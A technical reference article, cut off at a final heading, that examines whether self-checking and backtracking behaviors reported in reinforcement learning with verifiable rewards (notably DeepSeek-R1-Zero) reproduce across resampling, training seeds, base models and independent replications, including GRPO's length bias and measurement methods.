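# Do reasoning behaviors that emerge in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reproduce?

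## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and four kinds of repetition

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the better ones more probable. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a script can compare a final number with the known result or run code against test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. Its version kept the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced the learned reward model with a checking function.

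Teams that train models this way have reported that, besides scores rising, answers often grow longer and start to contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", followed by a second look at an earlier step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-known report of this kind, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described such habits as emerging from the training without anyone teaching them. Nobody disputes that they appeared once, but it is harder to say whether they appear dependably. The answer depends on whether researchers sample new answers from the same model, repeat the training run, repeat it on a different starting model, or have another team redo the whole project.

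### How the training works

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore answer the same problem differently on different tries. RLVR depends on this variation because the algorithm compares better attempts with worse ones. An answer sampled during training is called a rollout.

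Training can start from a model already fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning, or from a base model, which has only been pretrained on large amounts of text and, in some cases, trained further on selected data (mid-training). Applying RLVR directly to a base model is called "zero RL", and DeepSeek-R1-Zero made the approach famous. Most of the argument about emergence concerns zero RL because, if nobody fine-tuned the model on examples of self-checking, any checking in its answers must come from the earlier training text or from the reinforcement learning.

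The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem it samples a group of G answers, gives each a reward r, and converts the rewards into "advantages":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two right answers and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six wrong ones, with a force proportional to these numbers. Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation arrives at +1.62 and −0.54 instead, and *OR Else* (2026) lists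 this convention among the things that affect the estimate. The full objective also caps how far a single update can move the model, and many recipes add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy. (The original formula divides by answer length as well, which introduces a bias that matters for reading length curves.)

With outcome rewards, the formula gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A "wait" in a right answer is therefore reinforced as much as the line of algebra that solved the problem, even if the re-check after the "wait" accomplished nothing. If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't vary and the model learns nothing from that group. Right answers get a larger advantage when they are rarer, and a single right answer among eight gets about +2.65.

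DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Neither part directly rewarded verification or reflection. If those behaviors became more common, it was because they occurred in answers that scored well.

### What chance decides

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can strengthen only what the model samples. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) narrow this further in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, writing that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviors that appear in successful attempts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that if a base model never samples a correct answer, the algorithm gets no signal.

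When a rare behavior first appears in training depends partly on luck. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training alternated between sampling 8,192 answers and updating the model on them in 16 steps of 512 answers each. If the starting model shows a behavior in one answer in 100,000, the chance of seeing it in a given sampling phase is about 8 percent. The first occurrence would come after about 195 training steps on average, but the timing would vary widely. In one run in ten, the behavior would appear within about the first 20 steps, and in another one in ten it would still not have appeared after about 450.

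Training reinforces the behavior only if the answer containing it is correct. Suppose the model solves the problem in a quarter of its attempts, as in the example above, and the behavior doesn't affect correctness. Then three in four first appearances are in wrong answers, and the update makes the behavior even rarer. If the first appearance is in a correct answer, the behavior becomes slightly more common, so it is sampled more often and has more chances to be rewarded. A small early difference between two runs could therefore in principle grow into a large one. The calculation is simplified because it assumes the behavior's rate stays fixed until it first occurs. In a real network, all answers share the same weights, so updates on other answers will shift the rate even if none of them contains the behavior.

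By contrast, a behavior that the base model already shows in 5 percent of its answers would appear in about 410 answers per phase, some right and some wrong, so luck would largely average out. Behaviors that a base model already has should therefore reappear at similar times from run to run, while those it almost never shows should reappear irregularly or not at all.

Chance affects more than the sampling of rollouts. *WinDOM* (2026), which used GRPO to train a model to locate elements on a computer screen, reported that in its three runs the seed (the number that starts the random generator) controlled the choice of 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool, the order of those prompts, and the sampling of rollouts. All three runs started from the same weights. With LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of the whole network, the random starting values of those matrices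 also vary, as they did in the repeated runs of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026).

Fixing the seed does not remove all of this. Computers round their numbers, so the result of adding several numbers can depend on the order, which *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. A graphics processor may add in a different order when the software picks another low-level routine or when the number of requests it handles together changes. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes how a tiny numerical difference can switch the choice of subnetwork and change the output substantially. A difference in the last decimal place does not affect the answer unless it changes a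 sampled token, after which the rest of the answer can also change and receive a different reward.

Most recipes also use one program to sample answers and another to compute updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token from the same weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) warns that this mismatch can destabilize training. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) is a good example of careful seed control. Its training runs used base seed 42, and when a GRPO run resumed after an interruption, the software restored the saved state of every random generator. The paper still cautions that a new run on another system might not reproduce the same weights, because the team did not force the graphics processors to compute deterministically.

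### The behaviors, and how researchers detect them

Self-verification means checking an intermediate or final result within the same answer. Backtracking means abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point. Gandhi and colleagues give "Let's verify this result by..." as a typical opening for the first and "This approach won't work because..." for the second. The two often occur together, but a model can also confirm a result and continue, or drop an approach without having checked anything.

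"Aha moment" is the looser term and causes much confusion. *DeepSeek-R1* used it for a passage in which an intermediate version of the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait" and starts over, and also for a sudden increase during training in how often the model used the word "wait". Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, distinguished the sudden acquisition of complex reasoning behaviors during training from the model's writing the words "aha moment". d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for a point within an answer where the model gives up its first strategy for one that works better, whether or not it writes those words.

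Here, a training-time jump is a sudden rise in a behavior or in accuracy at some training step, and a mid-response shift is a change of strategy within one answer, whether or not it helps. Either can occur without the other. Mid-response shifts could become common so gradually that no training step stands out, and accuracy could jump because the model learned to format its answers correctly. A single transcript can show a mid-response shift, but showing a training-time jump requires measurements from many checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

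Researchers detect these behaviors in three ways:

- Keyword counts tally reflection markers, as when Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted occurrences of "wait" per 1,000 generated tokens.
- A judge model is a second language model that reads each answer against written criteria and labels the behaviors in it.
- A planted-error test gives the model two copies of a half-finished solution, one correct and one with a wrong arithmetic step, and compares how often it voices doubt after each.

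The choice of measurement method can determine the result. Keyword counts are easy to run and to repeat exactly, but they don't distinguish a real re-examination from a verbal tic. Judge models take meaning into account but make mistakes of their own. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report good agreement between their judge, GPT-4o, and the majority of human labelers (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But Kou and colleagues found that a judge could reverse a trend that human labels showed, so good agreement in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. Liu and colleagues cross-checked keywords against a judge, which guards against some errors of both methods. The planted-error test comes closest to showing whether the marker responds to anything, though it covers only the types of error that researchers plant.

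### Four kinds of repetition

The rest of this reference relies on a distinction that predates RLVR, between a trained model and the procedure that produced it. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) observed that most research on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, used a single trained copy. A finding about that copy, which they call the artifact, may not hold for the procedure. They trained 25 new copies with different starting weights and data orders. On most tasks the original fell within the range of the 25, but it beat all of them on one benchmark and did worse on another. These exceptions may reflect chance, small differences in the setup, or both.

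Two levels of repetition are too few for reinforcement learning on a base model, because the base model and the recipe can vary separately. The following four levels distinguish changes in the base model from changes in the recipe.

| Kind of repetition | What changes | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the same model again | The random draws at test time | The behavior belongs to this model and is more than one lucky answer |
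| A new training seed | Data order and sampling during training, which produce a new model | The recipe yields the behavior on this base model |
| Another base model | The starting weights and the pretraining data behind them | The behavior does not hinge on what one base model had already learned |
| Another team with its own recipe | Code, training problems, prompt and often the algorithm | The behavior survives changes in details that the first team may not have known were important |

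Sampling again takes little compute, and any claim about a model's habits needs it, since one transcript can't show how often a behavior occurs. A new training seed requires a whole training run, which is why many papers report only one. The number of seeds matters because a recipe that produces a behavior in only 37 percent of runs would still produce it in three runs out of three about one time in twenty. For 25 runs out of 25 to be equally likely, the recipe would have to produce the behavior in 89 percent of runs.

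Stable accuracy across seeds does not establish that behavior reproduces. *QLPO* (2026), a paper on shortening answers, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with ordinary GRPO under three seeds. Average accuracy was 68.7 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5, while average answer length was 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076, or nearly 12 percent of the mean. A smaller model showed the same pattern. The runs evidently reached about the same accuracy with noticeably different answer lengths, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, and length is only a crude proxy for checking and backtracking.

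If a recipe produces backtracking from one base model but not from another, the first result still stands, but its explanation changes because the base model must have contributed something. Failure by another team is harder to interpret, since so much differs at once. Xie and colleagues trained on logic puzzles with an algorithm called REINFORCE++, whereas Gandhi and colleagues used a number game and the older algorithm PPO. If their results had conflicted, the task, the algorithm or the model could each have been responsible. Success by another team can also mislead. Liu and colleagues noted that most attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the Qwen2.5 family of models, so successes by several teams may all depend on the same pretraining history.

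Published error bars seldom cover more than evaluation sampling, which takes the least compute of the four kinds of repetition. Kou and colleagues state that the open training histories they followed come from single runs, so their intervals cover only evaluation sampling, and *Decoupling Perception from Description* gives the same warning about its own intervals. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measured the missing variation by changing only the training seed, and found it roughly twice as large as the variation from sampling.

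## The DeepSeek-R1-Zero report and what its base model already did

DeepSeek published its account of DeepSeek-R1-Zero twice. In January 2025, the abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* described powerful reasoning behaviors that emerged "naturally" through reinforcement learning. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), came out in Nature in September. Its conclusion is worded a little more cautiously, with self-verification and reflection that "seemed to emerge organically". Both versions describe the same model, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters.

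The claim is that the behaviors became common during training and that training produced them. Verifying the second part requires knowing what DeepSeek-V3-Base did before training, and DeepSeek's papers say little about that.

### What DeepSeek reported

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers to the training problems grew longer throughout, which Guo and colleagues call an increase in "thinking time".

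The famous "aha moment" transcript is a single answer to the problem of finding the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After some lines that DeepSeek left out, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. The quartic was correct and factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a), from which the solution follows quickly. After restarting, the model squares both sides once and is considering a second squaring when the excerpt ends. In the lines that DeepSeek printed, the model starts over but neither corrects an error nor changes its method.

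The supplement to the Nature paper reports how often the model used ten "reflective" words chosen by three experts: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their count rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. Several of these words, especially "but" and "however", are common in any mathematical prose. The plotted values also run into the thousands, so they must be totals over many answers rather than rates per answer or per line. Such totals can rise just because the answers get longer. On a set of competition problems, Liu and colleagues later found that R1-Zero's answers were about eight times as long as the base model's. If the answers that DeepSeek counted grew by a similar factor, reflective words did not become a larger share of the text.

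The use of "wait" changed differently. According to the supplement, the word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. This is the jump during training in the DeepSeek report, and longer answers alone can't easily explain an increase from almost no occurrences to more than a thousand.

However, at almost the same time, at step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues write that accuracy and answer length both jumped at that step as a result. In the same paper, they attribute the growth in thinking time only to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which is hard to reconcile with that jump. The published description is too coarse to show whether the spikes in "wait" began before or after the change. A second run with a constant limit would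 help to show whether the change caused the spikes.

DeepSeek describes only one training run for R1-Zero, which used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. That is roughly 101,000 GPU hours, the same figure the supplement lists for R1-Zero (about $202,000 at an assumed rental price), so the published budget does not include a second full run. DeepSeek may have done other runs without reporting them, but the evidence it disclosed for the growth in reflective words and the onset of "wait" comes from one training seed.

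DeepSeek also applied zero RL to other base models. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. These runs are evidence about whether accuracy gains carry over to another base model, but the word counts are for R1-Zero alone.

The public chatbot model, DeepSeek-R1, is even weaker evidence. Before its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on reasoning that human annotators and a language model had rewritten in a conversational, first-person style, with a preference for examples containing reflection and verification. According to the supplement, the resulting "vivid reasoning patterns" mostly reflect DeepSeek's engineering. A "wait, I made a mistake" in a DeepSeek-R1 transcript is therefore weak evidence of what emerges without such examples.

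### Self-reflection in untrained base models

Within three weeks of DeepSeek's announcement, several teams had reported aha moments in small models. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a pilot study dated February 7, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the base models already behaved that way before reinforcement learning. They tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama 3 families on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, spread evenly over its five difficulty levels. Each model wrote eight answers per problem at each of ten temperatures (settings that control how random the sampling is) from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 40,000 answers per model.

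The team then searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck", "rethink", "try again" and "let's think again", using a list that humans had verified. Every family except Llama produced some. The Qwen2.5 models used them most, and models tended to produce more at higher temperatures. Another group had used a problem to illustrate an aha moment after training. The team gave the same problem to Qwen2.5-Math-7B without that training, and it corrected itself in much the same way.

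The team excluded "wait" from its list because the word may not indicate self-reflection. That is a sensible way to avoid false positives, but it means the pilot study doesn't test the most abrupt change DeepSeek reported in R1-Zero.

Much of what the base models wrote was useless. The team coined the term "superficial self-reflection" for this, which Liu and colleagues define as self-reflection that does not necessarily lead to a correct final answer. Reading the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found four patterns:

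- The model double-checks a correct result and confirms it.
- The model notices a wrong step and repairs it.
- The model "corrects" a right result into a wrong one, in one case replacing x = 12 with x = 4.
- The model re-examines its work over and over and never arrives at a valid answer.

The last two patterns count as superficial. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most self-reflection phrases occurred in wrong answers at every temperature, so the team concluded that base models are prone to superficial self-reflection.

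This conclusion is plausible, but the count is weak support for it. With the team's prompt format for Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solves only about a third of a standard set of MATH problems, so phrases scattered at random would also appear mostly in wrong answers. Hard problems probably lead to more re-checking as well as more errors. And because the team counted occurrences, one answer stuck in a loop can add dozens to the count. The individual cases are better evidence because they show what the re-check did.

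### The test on DeepSeek-V3-Base

The pilot study did not use DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero. Qwen2.5 was a particularly doubtful substitute because its base models behave as if they had already had some instruction tuning. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5 models answered every question when given no prompt template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of the models they tested, which suggests that it was close to a pure text predictor.

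The team ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template, and it also produced what they call "a decent amount" of self-reflection. The examples they print vary in quality. In one, "Aha!" only introduces a trigonometric identity. In another, while counting the elements of Pascal's triangle, the model writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula. The phrase in asterisks resembles internet forum writing. In a third, the model rejects a solution and proposes to check the problem's conditions again.

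For this paper the team tightened its detection by using fifteen phrases, such as "double-check", "re-examine" and "go over the steps", and having GPT-4o-mini judge each answer. This list, too, omits "wait". Combining the two methods removed false matches, such as when a model tries k = 1, 2, 3 and "check again" is just a step in its procedure, not a re-examination of earlier work.

These numbers can't be compared with DeepSeek's. The fifteen phrases and DeepSeek's ten words share no entries, although "check again" would also count as "check". The team also reports how many questions had self-reflection in at least one of eight answers, which makes a rare behavior look more common than it is. If a model reflects in 1 percent of its answers, about 8 percent of questions will have at least one such answer. If it reflects in 5 percent, about 34 percent of questions will. Even a finding of no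 self-reflection is unreliable, since the pilot study found no self-reflection phrases in Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama models frequently use "think again" according to the March paper.

The test does show that DeepSeek-V3-Base could already produce these passages, including ones with "wait", without reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues also ran R1-Zero on the same questions, and it reflected more often than its base model. To test whether reflection helped, they took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without self-reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others.

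Comparing answers to the same question is a good design, because it prevents hard questions from making reflection look harmful. It leaves another problem, though. A model is probably more likely to re-examine its work after something has gone wrong, so the reflective answers may start from a worse position, as hospital patients are sicker than other people without the hospital being the cause. There was also little room for improvement: R1-Zero scores 95.9 percent on a standard 500-problem selection from MATH, and where it nearly always succeeds, reflection can't raise accuracy much. The result rules out reading every "let me check" as a gain, but it doesn't show that the habit is worthless. The team itself notes that reflection might help exploration during training, which the comparison doesn't measure. (Later work on other models looks at whether mid-response shifts help.)

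### How dividing by length favors long wrong answers

Growing answer length is often treated as a sign of growing reflection. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth can come from a flaw in GRPO. As *DeepSeekMath* first published it, the objective averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers. Leaving aside the cap on update size and the penalty for drift, the update follows

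(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ / |oᵢ|) Σₜ ∇ log π(oᵢ,ₜ)

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and ∇ log π(oᵢ,ₜ) is the change to the weights that makes its t-th token more probable. Each token therefore gets a push of Aᵢ / |oᵢ|. The advantage is the same for all wrong answers in a group, but a long answer divides it among more tokens.

In the earlier group of eight answers with two right, a right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Dividing by length gives a wrong answer of 100 tokens −0.0058 per token and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens −0.00058. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. The same division makes training reinforce short right answers more strongly than long ones.

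If a model makes a mistake in 100 tokens and then adds 900 tokens of re-checking that changes nothing, the answer is still wrong, but each token gets only a tenth of the penalty it would have received without the re-checking. Such re-checking can therefore become more common in wrong answers, and raise the count of reflection markers, without ever having helped to solve a problem.

The team's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the answer's length. It also does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation, so A is the reward minus the group's mean, which is +0.75 or −0.25 in the example. The table gives the push per token with 1,000 as the constant.

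| Answer | GRPO with division by answer length | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0173 | +0.00075 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.00173 | +0.00075 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0058 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | −0.00025 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the learning rate can compensate for the overall scale. Removing the standard deviation addresses a separate bias toward questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by about 3 when one answer in eight is right, compared with 2 when four in eight are right.

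To test the change, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both algorithms. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. Wrong answers on the test problems were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. The bias therefore accounts for some, but not all, of the growth in this setting. The bias is also common outside GRPO. The formula for PPO does not divide by answer length, but all five open-source PPO implementations that the team inspected do, including those from two well-known attempts to reproduce R1-Zero.

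Whether the bias affected R1-Zero is less clear than the debate about it suggests. The formula that Guo and colleagues print compares the probabilities of whole answers and doesn't divide by length. If DeepSeek's code follows it, this bias was absent from the run. The lengths that Liu and colleagues measured on MATH questions are informative here:

| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base, average characters | R1-Zero, average characters |
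|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones before training and 1.65 times as long afterwards. A strong length bias should have increased that ratio. The comparison isn't decisive, because the averages leave out answers that hit the length limit, which may include the longest wrong ones. But it doesn't support attributing R1-Zero's longer answers to the bias.

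Length is weak evidence of reflection even without the bias. The pilot study trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A correct equation earned a reward of 1, a wrong but properly formatted one earned 0.1, and an unreadable answer earned nothing. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to finish on time and in the right format, and average length fell sharply as long, rambling answers disappeared. Then it began to earn the full reward by trying more combinations, and length surged. The dip and much of the timing come from the reward scheme, although the graph looks like a sudden awakening.

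In a second run, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 MATH problems, response length fell for about 1,700 gradient steps and then rose, but the number of self-reflection phrases did not rise and fall with it. That run was unfinished when the team published. DeepSeek's unsuccessful small models are another example. According to the supplement, they tended to repeat themselves as their answers lengthened.

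In the pilot study's Countdown run, the model reached a higher reward partly by retrying more often, which most people would count as a simple form of reflection. The study's summary therefore goes too far when it attributes the growth in length to reward optimization and not to the emergence of self-reflection. Optimizing the reward caused the growth, but partly by increasing the number of retries.

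### What pretraining contributes

If the passages were there before reinforcement learning, they presumably came from the pretraining text, as DeepSeek's own description suggests. According to the supplement, the training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base consisted of web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text deliberately added. But some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and the mathematics and code in the data exposed the model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". DeepSeek says that this allowed the base model to generate plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from, a much more modest account than the one in the abstract.

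The phrases also differ by model family. Liu and colleagues found "re-examine" and "verify again" among the most frequent phrases in Qwen2.5 answers but never in those of the DeepSeek models, and they suspect that differences in the pretraining data are the cause. Later experiments address where the word "wait" comes from.

DeepSeek offers one experiment as a counterargument, in which it trained Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 steps. That model came out in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so its pretraining data could not have contained reasoning in o1's style. After training, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek concludes that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself. But the evidence consists of accuracy scores, which don't show how often the model checked its work before or after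 training. People also wrote phrases like "let's check that again" on the web long before o1, so the pretraining data could still have included them.

Liu and colleagues studied pretraining more directly by varying it and keeping the rest constant. They applied Dr. GRPO to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B and measured average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the original model's average from 3.3 to 6.8 percent. After extra pretraining on mathematical web text, it raised the average from 6.0 to 14.8 percent. After a further round of pretraining, on questions joined to their solutions, the model scored almost zero before reinforcement learning and 20.7 percent after it, so its starting score did not predict its final one. This experiment also measured accuracy and not reflection, but it shows that the gains from the same reinforcement learning recipe can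 depend heavily on the pretraining data.

The prompt can hide what a base model has learned. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1 percent on the same benchmarks with no template and 7.9 percent with the R1-Zero template. Reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40 percent in both cases. Most of the gain of more than 30 points with the R1-Zero template therefore came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. Counts of reflection in base models presumably depend on the prompt as well, so a low count before training does not prove that the behavior was missing.

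### How much reinforcement learning added

The change in R1-Zero is still real. A behavior can exist in a base model but be too rare or clumsy to make a practical difference. If training raises its frequency from one in a hundred answers to half of answers, users will see the model behave differently, even though the base model could have written any individual passage. Reinforcement learning works this way. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and the pilot study describes training as turning superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection.

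R1-Zero fits that description reasonably well. It reflected more often than DeepSeek-V3-Base, and it corrected most of the base model's wrong answers on the 500 MATH questions. Nobody has isolated how much of the improvement reflection caused. Longer derivations, fewer slips and better choices of method would also raise accuracy, and the comparison of R1-Zero's answers with and without reflection is too confounded to separate their effects from reflection's.

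The test on DeepSeek-V3-Base contradicts the strong claim that reinforcement learning created these behaviors from nothing. The weaker claim, that it made them much more frequent, is credible but based on one run. By the earlier reasoning about chance, re-checking in general should reappear when someone repeats the training with a new seed. The sudden rise of "wait" after step 8,000 is less certain to recur, because the word was nearly absent at the start and its rise coincided with a change in the length limit.

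## Open replications of zero RL, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek released the weights of its models but, as Xie and colleagues pointed out, not the training code or data. Teams that wanted to repeat the R1-Zero experiment had to write the software and collect the problems themselves, so their training recipes differ from DeepSeek's. Nearly all of them also started from a different, smaller base model, because few groups can train one with 671 billion parameters. The teams agree that accuracy rises but disagree about checking and backtracking, partly because their models behaved differently and partly because they measured different things.

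### Logic puzzles and steady word counts

Xie and colleagues trained a model on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, every inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. A program generates the puzzles, so it can set their difficulty and provide the correct answer to each one. Training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles raised average accuracy from 19 to 89 percent. Within 1,000 steps, the average response grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens.

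Xie and colleagues then looked for an aha moment. The model never wrote the phrase, but by step 10 it was already reflecting, exploring alternatives, verifying and summarizing. Over the first 1,800 steps, "check", "verify", "let's" and "yet" slowly became more common, and Chinese words began to appear in English answers. None of the words the team tracked jumped in frequency, so they concluded that the training probably has no sudden aha moment.

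By step 10, the model had learned from only about 640 answers, with eight puzzles per step and eight answers per puzzle, at a low learning rate. So little training could hardly have created four complex behaviors, and the starting model most likely had them already. The main Logic-RL run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the run is not zero RL in the strict sense. The team also trained the plain base model and found nearly the same accuracy and reward curves, but that comparison did not cover the behaviors.

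As with DeepSeek's word counts, longer answers may account for some of the rise. Single words are also a poor guide to what the model is doing. Answers with "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards than answers without them, while answers with "recheck" earned lower ones, even though "re-evaluate" and "recheck" mean nearly the same thing.

### Ten base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied zero RL to ten base models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen families. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its version of GRPO does not divide the loss by answer length, so the bias toward long wrong answers that Liu and colleagues described cannot explain the paper's results.

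During training, the researchers tested the models on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and had GPT-4o label the answers for four behaviors: backtracking, verification, subgoal setting (splitting a problem into smaller steps) and enumeration (going through all the cases). They report the share of answers that contain each behavior and describe how the behaviors changed during training for eight of the ten models.

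| Base model | Judged behaviors over training |
|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0 to about 50 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Enumeration and verification rose three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold; verification and enumeration also grew |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | All were common from the start and changed little |
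| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | All stayed rare |

The base model clearly matters. Training changed the judged behaviors least in the two larger Qwen models, which are close relatives of the models most other replications used.

Accuracy rose in every case. Qwen2.5-7B's average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 55.2 percent, while the four behaviors hardly changed. Mistral-7B-v0.1's average rose from 5.3 to 18.6 percent, while the behaviors stayed rare. Higher accuracy after zero RL is therefore not evidence that a model has started to check its work.

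The rise in verification for Llama and DeepSeek-Math could simply reflect longer answers. DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers grew from about 300 to more than 1,200 tokens. If a model verifies rarely and at a constant rate per token, an answer four times as long is nearly four times as likely to contain a verification, which is about the increase observed. Zeng and colleagues instead take the close match between length and behavior as a sign that the model's reasoning patterns shifted. Length makes it much harder to explain the increase in Mistral-Small-24B, from almost none to half of all answers. In one of their examples, the trained model substitutes its solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, and tries another possibility.

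The comparison between base models is also imperfect, because the weaker models trained on easier problems and several of them had a simpler prompt. The team had good reason to do this. Mistral-7B-v0.1 seldom found a correct answer when trained on the hardest problems, and its answers grew longer without getting better. Qwen2.5-7B did best on the same problems. Still, the results in the table depend on the problems and prompts chosen to suit each base model, as well as on the model itself.

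In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, enumeration, verification and backtracking peaked at lower levels than in the run from the untouched base model. After 500 steps, enumeration and verification markedly declined later in the reinforcement learning. A modest amount of ordinary fine-tuning can therefore suppress behaviors that the same reinforcement learning would otherwise strengthen.

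Zeng and colleagues also warn that length can grow in an unhealthy way. They tracked the share of answers that hit the length limit and the average length of those that ended normally. For most models, fewer than 5 percent of answers hit the limit, while the normal answers lengthened steadily. Mistral-7B-v0.1 often hit the limit, and its long answers were incoherent text in several languages. A plot of average length alone would have made this look like longer reasoning.

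### What the judge found and the keywords missed

On DeepSeek-Math-7B, the team compared the behaviors labeled by its judge, GPT-4o, with a count of keywords that included "wait", "recheck", "alternatively" and "however". The keywords stayed rare throughout training, while the labeled behaviors rose significantly. When the team read the labeled passages, many contained real checks without any of the keywords. For example, one answer recalculated a dot product and two magnitudes before using them to find an angle.

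A keyword study of this model would have found no change, which makes negative results from keyword studies of any model less certain.

The judge could also overcount these behaviors. Its prompt included instructions to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviors and to watch for others not on the list. It may therefore label an ordinary calculation step as verification, and longer answers contain more steps to mislabel. Reading the labeled passages guards against the worst false positives but does not give an error rate. The increase on Mistral-Small-24B is probably too large to be an artifact of the prompt, but a threefold increase from a low level could be partly due to it.

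### The acceleration near step 680

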